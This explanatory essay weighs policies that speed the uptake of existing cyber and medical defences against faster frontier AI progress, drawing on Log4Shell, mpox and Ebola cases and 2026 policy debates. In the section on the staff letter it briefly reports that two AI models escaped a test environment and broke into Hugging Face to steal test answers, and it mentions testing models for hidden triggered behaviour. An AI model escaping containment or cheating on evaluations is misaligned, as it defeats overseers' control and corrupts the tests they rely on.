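# Policies that speed the uptake of defences, compared with faster AI progress

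## The steps between a defensive discovery and real protection

Uptake is the use of a defence by those it should protect, as distinct from its invention. An uptake policy is a public measure meant to get existing or nearly ready defences used sooner or more widely. For example, a government might order its agencies to install security updates by a fixed date, or buy and store vaccines before an outbreak. Some people argue instead that building more capable frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) sooner is a better route to protection, because such models find software flaws and design medicines faster.

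Much of the disagreement is about which steps take the most time. After someone discovers a defence, many people have to act, mostly in a fixed order, before it protects anybody. In both software and medicine, small specialist teams carry out the early steps, and thousands of separate offices, clinics and warehouses carry out the late ones.

### From a software flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a web server might run any command that a visitor types into the "name" field of a form. An exploit is a working method of attacking through that flaw, such as the exact text to type into the field. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, perhaps a few lines that make the server treat the name as plain text.

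Someone first has to find the flaw. The software's makers confirm the flaw, then write and release a patch. After that, every organisation or person that runs the software has to install the patch on their own machines.

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a vulnerability on a system that lacks the patch. If a hospital waits until 10 March to install a patch released on 10 January, its window lasts two months, or longer if attackers knew of the flaw before the release. Each system has its own window, which ends when the patch is installed on that system, not when it is released.

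Defenders also need a common name for each flaw. The CVE Program, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, gives each one a unique identifier so that people and tools can refer to it unambiguously. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in the logging software Log4j. According to the programme's *About CVE Records*, an approved numbering authority assigns the identifier and adds a description, and the programme then posts the record on its website.

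Installing a patch takes many steps, which Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) list in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, guidelines from the US standards agency NIST. An operator must know which software it runs and learn that a flaw affects it. Staff then rank the patch against others, schedule it, obtain it, check that it is genuine and test it. They install it, often restart the system, confirm that the patch took effect and keep checking that nobody has undone it. Operators can have good reasons for delay. Some machines can go offline only during a monthly maintenance period, and the makers of some safety-critical equipment forbid customers to update it before certification. Longer testing also lowers the chance that the patch breaks something, but it gives attackers more time.

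### Log4Shell: sixteen days to a patch, years to install it

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other products. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the history of one flaw in Log4j, widely known as Log4Shell. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the review, examined major cyber incidents for the US government.

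In July 2013 Log4j's maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let the software look up data on other computers. The feature also responded to text inside log messages, so an attacker who could get a chosen phrase into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the problem more than eight years later, on 24 November 2021. The maintainers were reviewing possible fixes by 29 November, adopted one on 5 December and tagged a trial version the next day. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working exploit. The maintainers hurried out the official patch, along with the CVE number, on 10 December, sixteen days after the report.

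The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but it could not verify this. If so, developing the fix in public revealed the flaw before operators had an official patch to install.

Attackers and researchers moved quickly. One technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication, and within five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second. Operators often did not know where they used Log4j, because nobody keeps a customer list for a free component buried inside other products. Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and the maintainers had issued three further versions by 28 December. On 17 December CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the problem. One cabinet department reported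 spending 33,000 hours on it, and the Board found that such work delayed the response to other vulnerabilities. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

Download figures so far fit that forecast. Sonatype, a security company that runs the main public repository for Java components, found in 2022 that 40% of Log4j downloads were vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. The share had fallen to 13% by late 2024 and stayed at roughly that level in 2025, when Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* counted about 40 million vulnerable downloads out of nearly 300 million. Sonatype sells tools for this problem. Its figures also count downloads, not running systems, so the number of exposed machines remains unknown. Still, the same analysis found that about 95% of the vulnerable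 components downloaded already had a safer version, and only around 0.5% had no fix.

Faster discovery alone does not protect people who use software that no longer gets patches. Hackread's *Patch Now* describes a flaw that an autonomous AI research system found in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. Of the Struts downloads Sonatype examined, 98% were versions past their end of life, meaning their makers no longer issue patches for them.

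The Log4j case is also a reason to be careful about measuring protection in days. The Board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure and judged that exploitation was lower than many experts had predicted, though it noted that nobody collects authoritative figures. A long exposure window gives attackers an opportunity, but the amount of harm depends on how they use it.

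### From a vaccine candidate to a dose

A medical countermeasure (MCM) is a vaccine, drug, test or protective device that people use against a biological, chemical or similar threat. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *MCM Emergency Use Authorities*, in an emergency they may come from the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve, or from state and local supplies, and health workers usually dispense them.

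Researchers design a candidate vaccine and test it in the laboratory and in animals, then in human trials of increasing size. A regulator authorises it, factories make it, shippers and health services deliver it, and a health worker gives it to someone. Unlike a software patch, which costs almost nothing to copy, every dose has to be manufactured, and many have to be kept cold in transit.

An emergency use authorisation shortens the wait for a regulator. It is permission to use a medical product in an emergency before full approval. Under FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify such authorisations. The agency must then reach four conclusions:

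- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective";
- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Ordinary approval requires stronger evidence that a product works than emergency authorisation does. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) describes near-daily emergency authorisations during the Covid-19 pandemic.

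### An approved vaccine that took five years to reach Congo

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox. The FDA approved MVA-BN, a vaccine against both diseases, in September 2019, according to CIDRAP's *FDA OKs first human monkeypox vaccine (also protective against smallpox)*. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had the most cases in Africa's 2024 outbreaks, gave its first doses in October 2024.

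*Aligning Licensure and Recommended Use to Expedite Vaccine Access*, a commentary by O'Hara and Halabi (2026), covers the last of those years. A new strain was spreading in late 2023, and the country counted over 14,000 cases that year, up from about 5,000 in 2022. National vaccine advisers recommended vaccination in February 2024, but the national regulator did not grant emergency approval until May. Months of negotiation with donors followed, partly over who would pay if the vaccine injured someone. The World Health Organization (WHO), which had been receiving data from the manufacturer since 2023, added the vaccine to its prequalification list on 13 September 2024. Prequalification opens the way to pooled international purchase. The news column *Public health round-up* records that date and UNICEF's emergency tender for doses on 31 August.

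Delivery came next. UNICEF's *Democratic Republic of the Congo starts mpox vaccination in high-priority provinces* (2024) reports that 265,000 donated doses reached Kinshasa in September and that UNICEF arranged the shipment and customs clearance. Health workers needed training, and the doses needed storage and transport. By the time vaccination began on 5 October, the country had reported more than 30,000 suspected and confirmed cases and 990 deaths that year, according to WHO Africa's *The Democratic Republic of the Congo kicks off mpox vaccination*.

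O'Hara and Halabi attribute much of the delay to regulatory caution, and the half-year before emergency approval supports them. They also mention shortages of laboratory tests, limited cold storage and weak government control over the affected towns, which faster approval would not have fixed. Vaccine doses were scarce too. *The 2024 Public Health Emergency of International Concern* cites an estimate that controlling mpox in the African countries where it is endemic would take 20 million doses, about 75 times what Congo had received.

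Neighbouring Rwanda moved much faster in the same autumn. Its government declared an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, on 27 September 2024. The regulator approved the import of an experimental vaccine three days later, and vaccination began within ten days of the declaration. The developers had already finished early safety tests, so Rwanda could run the emergency programme as a clinical trial. About 1,700 people received the vaccine, and the outbreak ended with 66 cases and 15 deaths. Because the trial had no comparison group, it cannot show how much the vaccine helped contain the outbreak.

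When an epidemic of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola began in eastern Congo in 2026, no regulator had approved a vaccine against it. By 12 August the country had more than 4,600 suspected cases and 2,186 deaths, and the first human trial of a purpose-made vaccine had started only in late July. Policies that speed delivery could not help at this earlier step, because the vaccine was still being tested.

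### Where each kind of policy acts

Uptake policies differ in whom they push and in which delay they attack.

| Kind of policy | Who has to act differently | Main step in software | Main step in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to operators | Organisations that run systems | Installation | Little direct use |
| Duties on makers | Companies that sell products | Writing and releasing patches | Testing and manufacture |
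| Liability | Whoever would pay for harm | Release, sometimes installation | Authorisation and supply |
| Money and warnings | Maintainers, operators, health services | Any step short of staff or information | Manufacture, delivery, giving doses |
| Advance approval and stockpiles | Regulators and public buyers | Little direct use | Authorisation, manufacture, delivery |

Orders to operators include CISA's binding operational directives, which US federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA (2026) issued the latest major one, BOD 26-04, on 10 June. It ranks flaws partly by whether they appear in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog and sets a three-day limit for the riskiest, according to the legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. It also lets agencies delay low-risk patches, so it shifts effort between patches as well as speeding some up. FedRAMP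 (2026), which sets security rules for cloud services used by the US government, has chosen 7 December 2026 as the date for adopting matching rules.

Legal duties on product makers shift work away from operators. The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, apply from 11 December 2027. After the Log4j vulnerability, the Cyber Safety Review Board made the related recommendation of better tools for software bills of materials, which list a program's components. It also asked the government to explore a transparency requirement for its suppliers. Software bills of materials would have shown many operators where their copies of Log4j were.

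Under strict liability, people harmed by a defective product are owed compensation even if nobody proves the producer was careless. New EU liability rules that cover software apply from 9 December 2026. A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it met a stated standard. In medicine, fear of liability can delay a defence, as happened in Congo's dispute over vaccine injuries. A government may speed uptake by taking on that liability itself.

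Funding and warnings don't require anyone to adopt a defence. The Board recommended more investment in open source security and a trial of paid maintenance for components that critical services depend on. CISA publicly warned about Log4j the day the patch came out.

Advance approval and stockpiling allow late steps to be taken before an emergency. The FDA encourages developers to submit data on a promising product before they request authorisation, and it can issue an emergency authorisation when an emergency is only a significant possibility. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* records an August 2025 determination that New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, posed such a possibility. US law also allows governments to stockpile a countermeasure before the FDA approves it.

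### Faster discovery or faster use

In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed a list of measures in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, after assessing an open letter in which employees of AI companies had asked governments to "pace" frontier AI. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance. The amount of protection lost to pacing depends heavily on where the main delays are in the two chains. Slower AI leaves people exposed for longer if the main delay is in discovering defences. But if most of the delay is in installing or delivering them, governments could slow AI somewhat and lose little protection, provided they worked on those late steps.

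More capable AI mainly speeds the early steps (finding flaws, writing patches, designing candidates), while uptake policy mainly speeds the late ones. The division is rough, since a model can help an operator test a patch and a public grant can pay for flaw-hunting. The two also affect each other. CISA issued its 2026 directive partly because AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw, which would make slow installation more dangerous than it was in 2021.

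A fair comparison of the two routes divides the harm each prevents by the new expected harm it creates, a ratio called defence per unit of risk. Expected harm depends on both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, so a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a near-certain nuisance. A patch deadline prevents break-ins, and its new harm is mostly outages when agencies install patches they have barely tested. Authorising a vaccine early prevents infections but risks side effects that a longer trial would have caught. For a more capable model, the new harm includes attackers' use of the same abilities.

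Only harm that would otherwise have occurred counts as prevented, so a deadline's benefit excludes patches that agencies were about to install anyway. A very safe measure can score well on the ratio while preventing almost nothing, so the total harm prevented matters too. Credit is hard to divide when a model finds a flaw and an order gets the patch installed, because neither would have protected the system alone.

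## The case for speeding uptake first

Supporters of this view hold that governments can prevent a great deal of harm with existing defences, and should work to spread their use before counting on more capable AI. Parts of the case come from writers on "resilience", "adaptation" and "defensive acceleration", who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no single author makes all of it. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, turned some of these ideas into detailed recommendations.

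### Many defences already exist

The slow replacement of vulnerable Log4j copies is the plainest example.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more broadly for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They note that critics have long faulted governments for underinvesting in areas such as pandemic prevention. They also argue that the defences that protect people from bioterrorism today, such as limits on dangerous materials and equipment, will also protect them from AI-assisted bioterrorism.

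Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software makers and users responded with safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, better patching and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. Attackers and defenders could both get free tools that found flaws at a scale no human could match, and defenders made using them routine. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

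This history only partly supports the case for speeding uptake, because safer browsers and automated testing were inventions, and the essay does not separate their contribution from that of better patching.

### Uptake gives attackers little

An installed patch or a stored respirator does not help attackers, but a more capable model can help anyone with access to it. Attackers can also use new abilities sooner because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, they can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. So even if a new model helped both sides equally, defenders could fall behind for months, and policies that speed their adoption would shorten that period.

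Speeding uptake can still give attackers a little help, however. A patch shows them where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Some measures that supporters favour also give defenders AI tools for finding flaws, and those tools would be just as useful to anyone who stole them.

### The benefit does not depend on faster AI

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret", meaning they help whatever happens to AI. Examples are early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. The fourth group includes releasing models openly and spreading AI widely for defensive use. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

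Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reach a similar position by a different route. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. Society can act at several points after a model is available. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing e-mails that trick a company's staff into giving up access:

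- Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by hiding staff contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training and tight limits on who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company might, for example, have planted false documents among the real ones.

Bernardi and colleagues favour investing in adaptation because controls on AI itself weaken over time. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can afford to build a given capability, governments find it harder to police them all, but staff training works no matter who built the attacker's model. Adaptation can be slow, though, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after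 its harms were widely understood.

### The staff letter and the Institute for Progress report

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement had 1,224 signatories within a day and more than 1,300 by 4 August, when the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

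The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement followed a breach in which two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment. The models broke into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

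Nine days after the statement, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) published the Institute for Progress's assessment, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. They found empirical support for the claim that companies are increasingly automating AI research, but judged that the other two claims, that this is dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative argument. In a summary for a general audience, they said they were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

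The proposed pacing is conditional. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. One example is an AI system that develops efficient ways to break widely used encryption. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power out of the risky work. Those resources could go to diffusion (running existing models for more customers and building new applications), or to making models safer or society more resilient. Under this scheme, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

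The proposal treats uptake and pacing as complementary, but the resources may not be the ones needed. Many of the late steps need more hospital technicians, maintenance time and refrigerated transport, which AI researchers and chips cannot supply.

The Institute for Progress report also sets five criteria for "low-regret" policy. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
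- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Most uptake policies easily pass the first four tests, because they don't restrict AI development and they help against ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks. Whether they pass the fifth is less certain. An order for federal agencies to install patches creates little new power, but product rules for a whole industry create more, and those rules may be easier for large firms to meet than for small ones.

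### Which recommendations concern uptake

Only two of the 23 recommendations deal directly with resilience, one on cybersecurity and one on biosecurity. Each contains several proposals, and not all of them concern the use of existing defences.

| Proposal | What it would do | Does it speed uptake? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Patchlight | Use frontier AI for three years to find and patch flaws in open-source code; give tools and computing power to critical infrastructure defenders | Partly; much of the work is finding flaws and writing patches |
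| The Great Refactor | Use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors | Partly; users would still have to install the new versions |
| AI Security Office | Test AI systems for hidden behaviour that a trigger can set off | No; this is mostly testing and research |
| Continuous forensics | Use AI to run, all the time, the deep investigations that firms usually buy after a break-in | Partly; it extends an existing service but needs new tools |
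| Shared threat hunting | Have companies pool data to track AI-run attacks | No; the systems do not exist yet |
| Hardening key targets | Strengthen cloud and service companies whose systems give access to thousands of others | Yes |
| DNA order screening | Require companies that make DNA to check customers and orders | Yes |
| Model tests and data limits | Assess models for biological risk; pilot limits on access to the most dangerous pathogen data | No; these act on AI and its inputs |
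| Pathogen early warning | Spend $80 million a year adding broad genetic sequencing to existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients | Yes |
| Stockpiles and standby factories | Keep respirators, countermeasures and manufacturing capacity ready | Yes |
| Antiviral purchase commitments | Promise in advance to buy drugs that work against many viruses | Partly; the promise also encourages invention |
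| Cleaner indoor air | Run large trials of ultraviolet light and disinfecting vapours, update a building standard and pay building owners to adopt the equipment | Partly; the trials come first |

The biosecurity proposals come closer to uptake policy than the cyber ones. The argument for starting early on biosecurity is that AI will help biological attackers more than defenders. None of the cyber proposals would set a patching deadline, make anyone liable for leaving a known flaw open, or require operators to install patches. They mostly add new tools and patches, so much of the patching delay seen after Log4Shell would remain.

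The timetable makes this gap more serious. Fist and colleagues estimated in August that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about eight months. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, by the end of 2026. That left the United States about four months to prepare. Operation Patchlight would take three years, and the Great Refactor has a target date of 2030. Measures that use finished defences, such as hardening key targets, are the most likely to help within months, so they support the case for speeding uptake better than much of the cyber list does.

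### Whether AI should slow down

Supporters of speeding uptake disagree most about what to do about AI itself. Fist and colleagues would prepare to pace AI development, but act only if a company crosses a threshold. They also see resilience as a way to postpone the point at which pacing is needed. They argue that the government would not have needed to restrict the deployment of Mythos if American systems had been highly secure, with fast channels for patching.

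They would also gain time by widening the American lead, through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and by stopping rivals from training on the outputs of US models. They think the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Kapoor and Narayanan expect much less from limits on who can have capable models. They think such limits would create a gap of a few months at most, and that enforcing them would require ever more intrusive control over research and releases. A single leak or a cheaper training method could then undo the effort. They accept that giving defenders early access to new models could help. They object to restricting who has powerful AI, which differs from limiting how fast everyone advances, although pacing would face similar enforcement problems.

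Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. They recommend that companies release frontier models in stages, so that the rest of society has time to prepare. They also want governments to encourage defensive AI, since a frontier model could find and fix flaws before weaker, widely available models can exploit them. On that point they agree with people who want faster AI.

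Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his position defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, and he thinks attempts to hold technology back cannot work forever. He proposes a strong uptake policy that would make a machine's owner liable if an AI hacks the machine and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Hospitals, data centres and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their equipment.

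If liability proved too weak, Buterin proposes going further, with the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large-scale AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly authorisation. He regards this as a stopgap, because he expects that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably do about five years later. More recently he has emphasised AI itself as a defensive tool. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports his argument that AI can help with formal verification, which is mathematically proving that software behaves as specified.

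Others accept much of the policy but reject the reasons for it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their conclusions may be right, though because AI, in its view, is unlike earlier technologies. It argues that the West must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, takes nearly the opposite view. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that human security measures become futile once AI systems begin improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, installing patches is still worthwhile, but it cannot replace slowing AI down.

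### What has to be true

Several factual claims have to hold for uptake to deserve priority. Some are hard to test, because resilience has no simple unit. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) outlines one approach: choose an outcome, such as resilience to a forecast shock, identify the capacities that should produce it, and then design a way to measure them. The claims are these:

- Existing or nearly ready defences would prevent a large share of the harm. If attackers mostly use flaws that nobody has patched, or an outbreak involves a disease with no vaccine, faster use of today's defences will achieve little.
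- Deadlines, liability, funding and advance approvals change what people would have done anyway.
- The side effects of rushed patches and early authorisations stay small.
- Governments can carry the policies out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt this of the United States. Resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money, while the president can restrict a few AI companies by order.
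- More capable AI would add less protection than wider use of the models and defences already available, because its discoveries pile up at installation and delivery.
- Attackers' abilities grow slowly enough for uptake to keep up. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI cyber capabilities at roughly five months, so a policy that takes two years to change behaviour may arrive after the threat has changed.

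## The case for faster AI first

People who would put faster AI progress first argue that the most important defences will come from models more capable than today's, and that defenders need those models before attackers get them. They also argue that policies to speed the uptake of today's defences spread tools that better attacks will soon defeat.

Few people hold this view without conditions, so the strongest version of the case draws on people who would not all endorse it. Dario Amodei (2026) supplies several of its premises in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but the same essay calls for mandatory safety tests and a government power to block dangerous models. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote "We must slow the pace" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI calls its position "controlled acceleration". President Trump and other senior US officials oppose a slowdown more flatly, though mostly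 because they want to stay ahead of China.

### Defences that nobody has invented yet

Policies that speed uptake, such as ordering hospitals to install software patches, only help when a defence already exists. There was no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo Ebola when it spread in 2026. Doctors also lack a broad-spectrum antiviral, a single drug that works well against many unrelated viruses. Nor does anyone have a reliable method for aligning very advanced AI, which means making it pursue the goals people intend.

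Amodei expects AI to produce drug candidates for diseases that nobody has treated successfully, and to create new kinds of therapy, as researchers did with antibodies and cell therapies. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research, partly for this purpose. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory pairs the model with supercomputers to design medical countermeasures, according to the Miami Herald.

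But designing a drug is only the start. OpenAI concedes in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "biology is physical", and progress also needs laboratories, factories and clinics. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the US or European regulatory pipeline, and warns that without reforms AI "will simply jam or overload this system". Supporters of uptake can reply that trials and factories should come first, since extra candidates would only lengthen the queue. It would help to know whether newer models design drugs that older ones could not, and whether those drugs succeed more often in human trials, because the number of candidates will not settle the question.

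The argument is different for alignment, because the missing defence protects people from the AI itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that some safety work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has to wait until the dangerous system exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker models. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

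In his model, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause before wide deployment, usually for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". One cost he lists for a badly timed pause is longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

The model assumes the burst of safety progress, though, and Amodei uses a similar premise to reach nearly the opposite advice. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. In his view they can learn a great deal from today's models, so he would slow down now and spend an extra year or two studying them. Supporters of uptake can add that some safeguards already exist and could spread faster. For example, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, and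 Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The best evidence would be a record of whether alignment methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. If they usually fail, Bostrom's case for reaching the real system sooner is stronger, but there is also more reason to fear that system.

Bostrom also makes a broader calculation, which concerns ageing and disease more than attacks. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

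(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the same sum would give a limit of 33%.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to this and to Bostrom's silence on consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom says his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

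### Rivals who will get there anyway

OpenAI writes in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "attackers will not wait" and that strong hacking abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source models improve. If so, defenders have only a temporary lead, and what matters is how much protection they can build before it ends.

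David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). If the lead is eight months, and American companies paused AI development for six months while Chinese companies continued, the lead would shrink to two months. American defenders would then have much less time with the better models.

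Officials make the same point in terms of national power. Two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead, but said AI companies should answer for what they create. Both remarks appear in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Amodei's reason for urgency is that he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

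These are good reasons to worry about a one-sided pause, but weaker reasons to speed up AI progress, because they do not show that a better American model would make American hospitals harder to attack.

The eight-month calculation also assumes that a rival's speed is fixed. Amodei himself said in January that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and he wants tighter limits on chip exports. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes America's lead in computing power as a safety strategy. If Amodei and OpenAI are right, the United States can lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals, as Fist and colleagues also propose, without speeding up its own companies.

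Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that the lead is short but draws a different conclusion. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. It therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international deal with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

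Whether China would agree is unknown, but there are some signs of interest. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

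Supporters of uptake see a short lead as a reason to install defences quickly, since a hospital needs its patches before the rival model arrives, whoever built the first one. Changes in the gap between leaders and followers would test the argument about rivals. If the leaders slowed down and the followers kept improving at the old rate, the argument would be largely right. If the followers slowed too, because they had been copying the leaders or had run short of chips, pacing would set defenders back less than calculated.

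### Models that install their own fixes

More capable AI might remove the delays in deploying patches as well as those in developing them. After Log4Shell, operators spent thousands of hours looking for copies of one component. An AI agent could in principle search every machine, write or fetch the patch, test it on a copy of the system, install it overnight and undo the change if something broke. It might even write a fix for abandoned software, which a patch deadline cannot do.

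This is the most serious challenge to the case for uptake policies, which depends on discoveries being made faster than they are installed. If AI agents could clear the backlog, faster AI progress would itself speed uptake.

OpenAI is confident that advanced AI can favour defence through faster patching and better detection, but its cyber plan gives no measurements of either. OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities cannot run frontier cyber models themselves, and hopes to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security companies and CISA-supported programmes.

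Even a very capable agent needs permission to restart a hospital's machines, and the maker of a scanner may forbid changes until they are certified. An agent that can alter every computer in an organisation would also attract attackers. Supporters of uptake would say that somebody has to pay the intermediaries and settle the permissions, and that today's models could already do much of the work if that happened. A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without such agents, measuring both the time from a patch's release to its installation and the outages that followed.

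Amodei makes a similar argument about medicine. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, reducing the need for tests in several animal species, or narrow the range of doses that a trial has to try. It might also build a comparison group from existing data, so that a trial could recruit fewer people. He asks regulators to develop standards now so that they can accept these methods as soon as they work. The benefit of faster AI here depends on a government preparing in advance to approve them, which is itself an uptake policy.

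### Laws take years and models take months

Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that by June 2026 AI models were producing most of the code at the leading AI firms, though four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line. Congress can take several years to pass a law. In July 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) called a major AI bill unlikely that year, and in September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive.

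Slow legislation can also target the wrong threat. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He thinks a company with a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can change its own rules, but amending a statute is much harder. By contrast, a developer can send customers a better defensive tool in the week it is ready.

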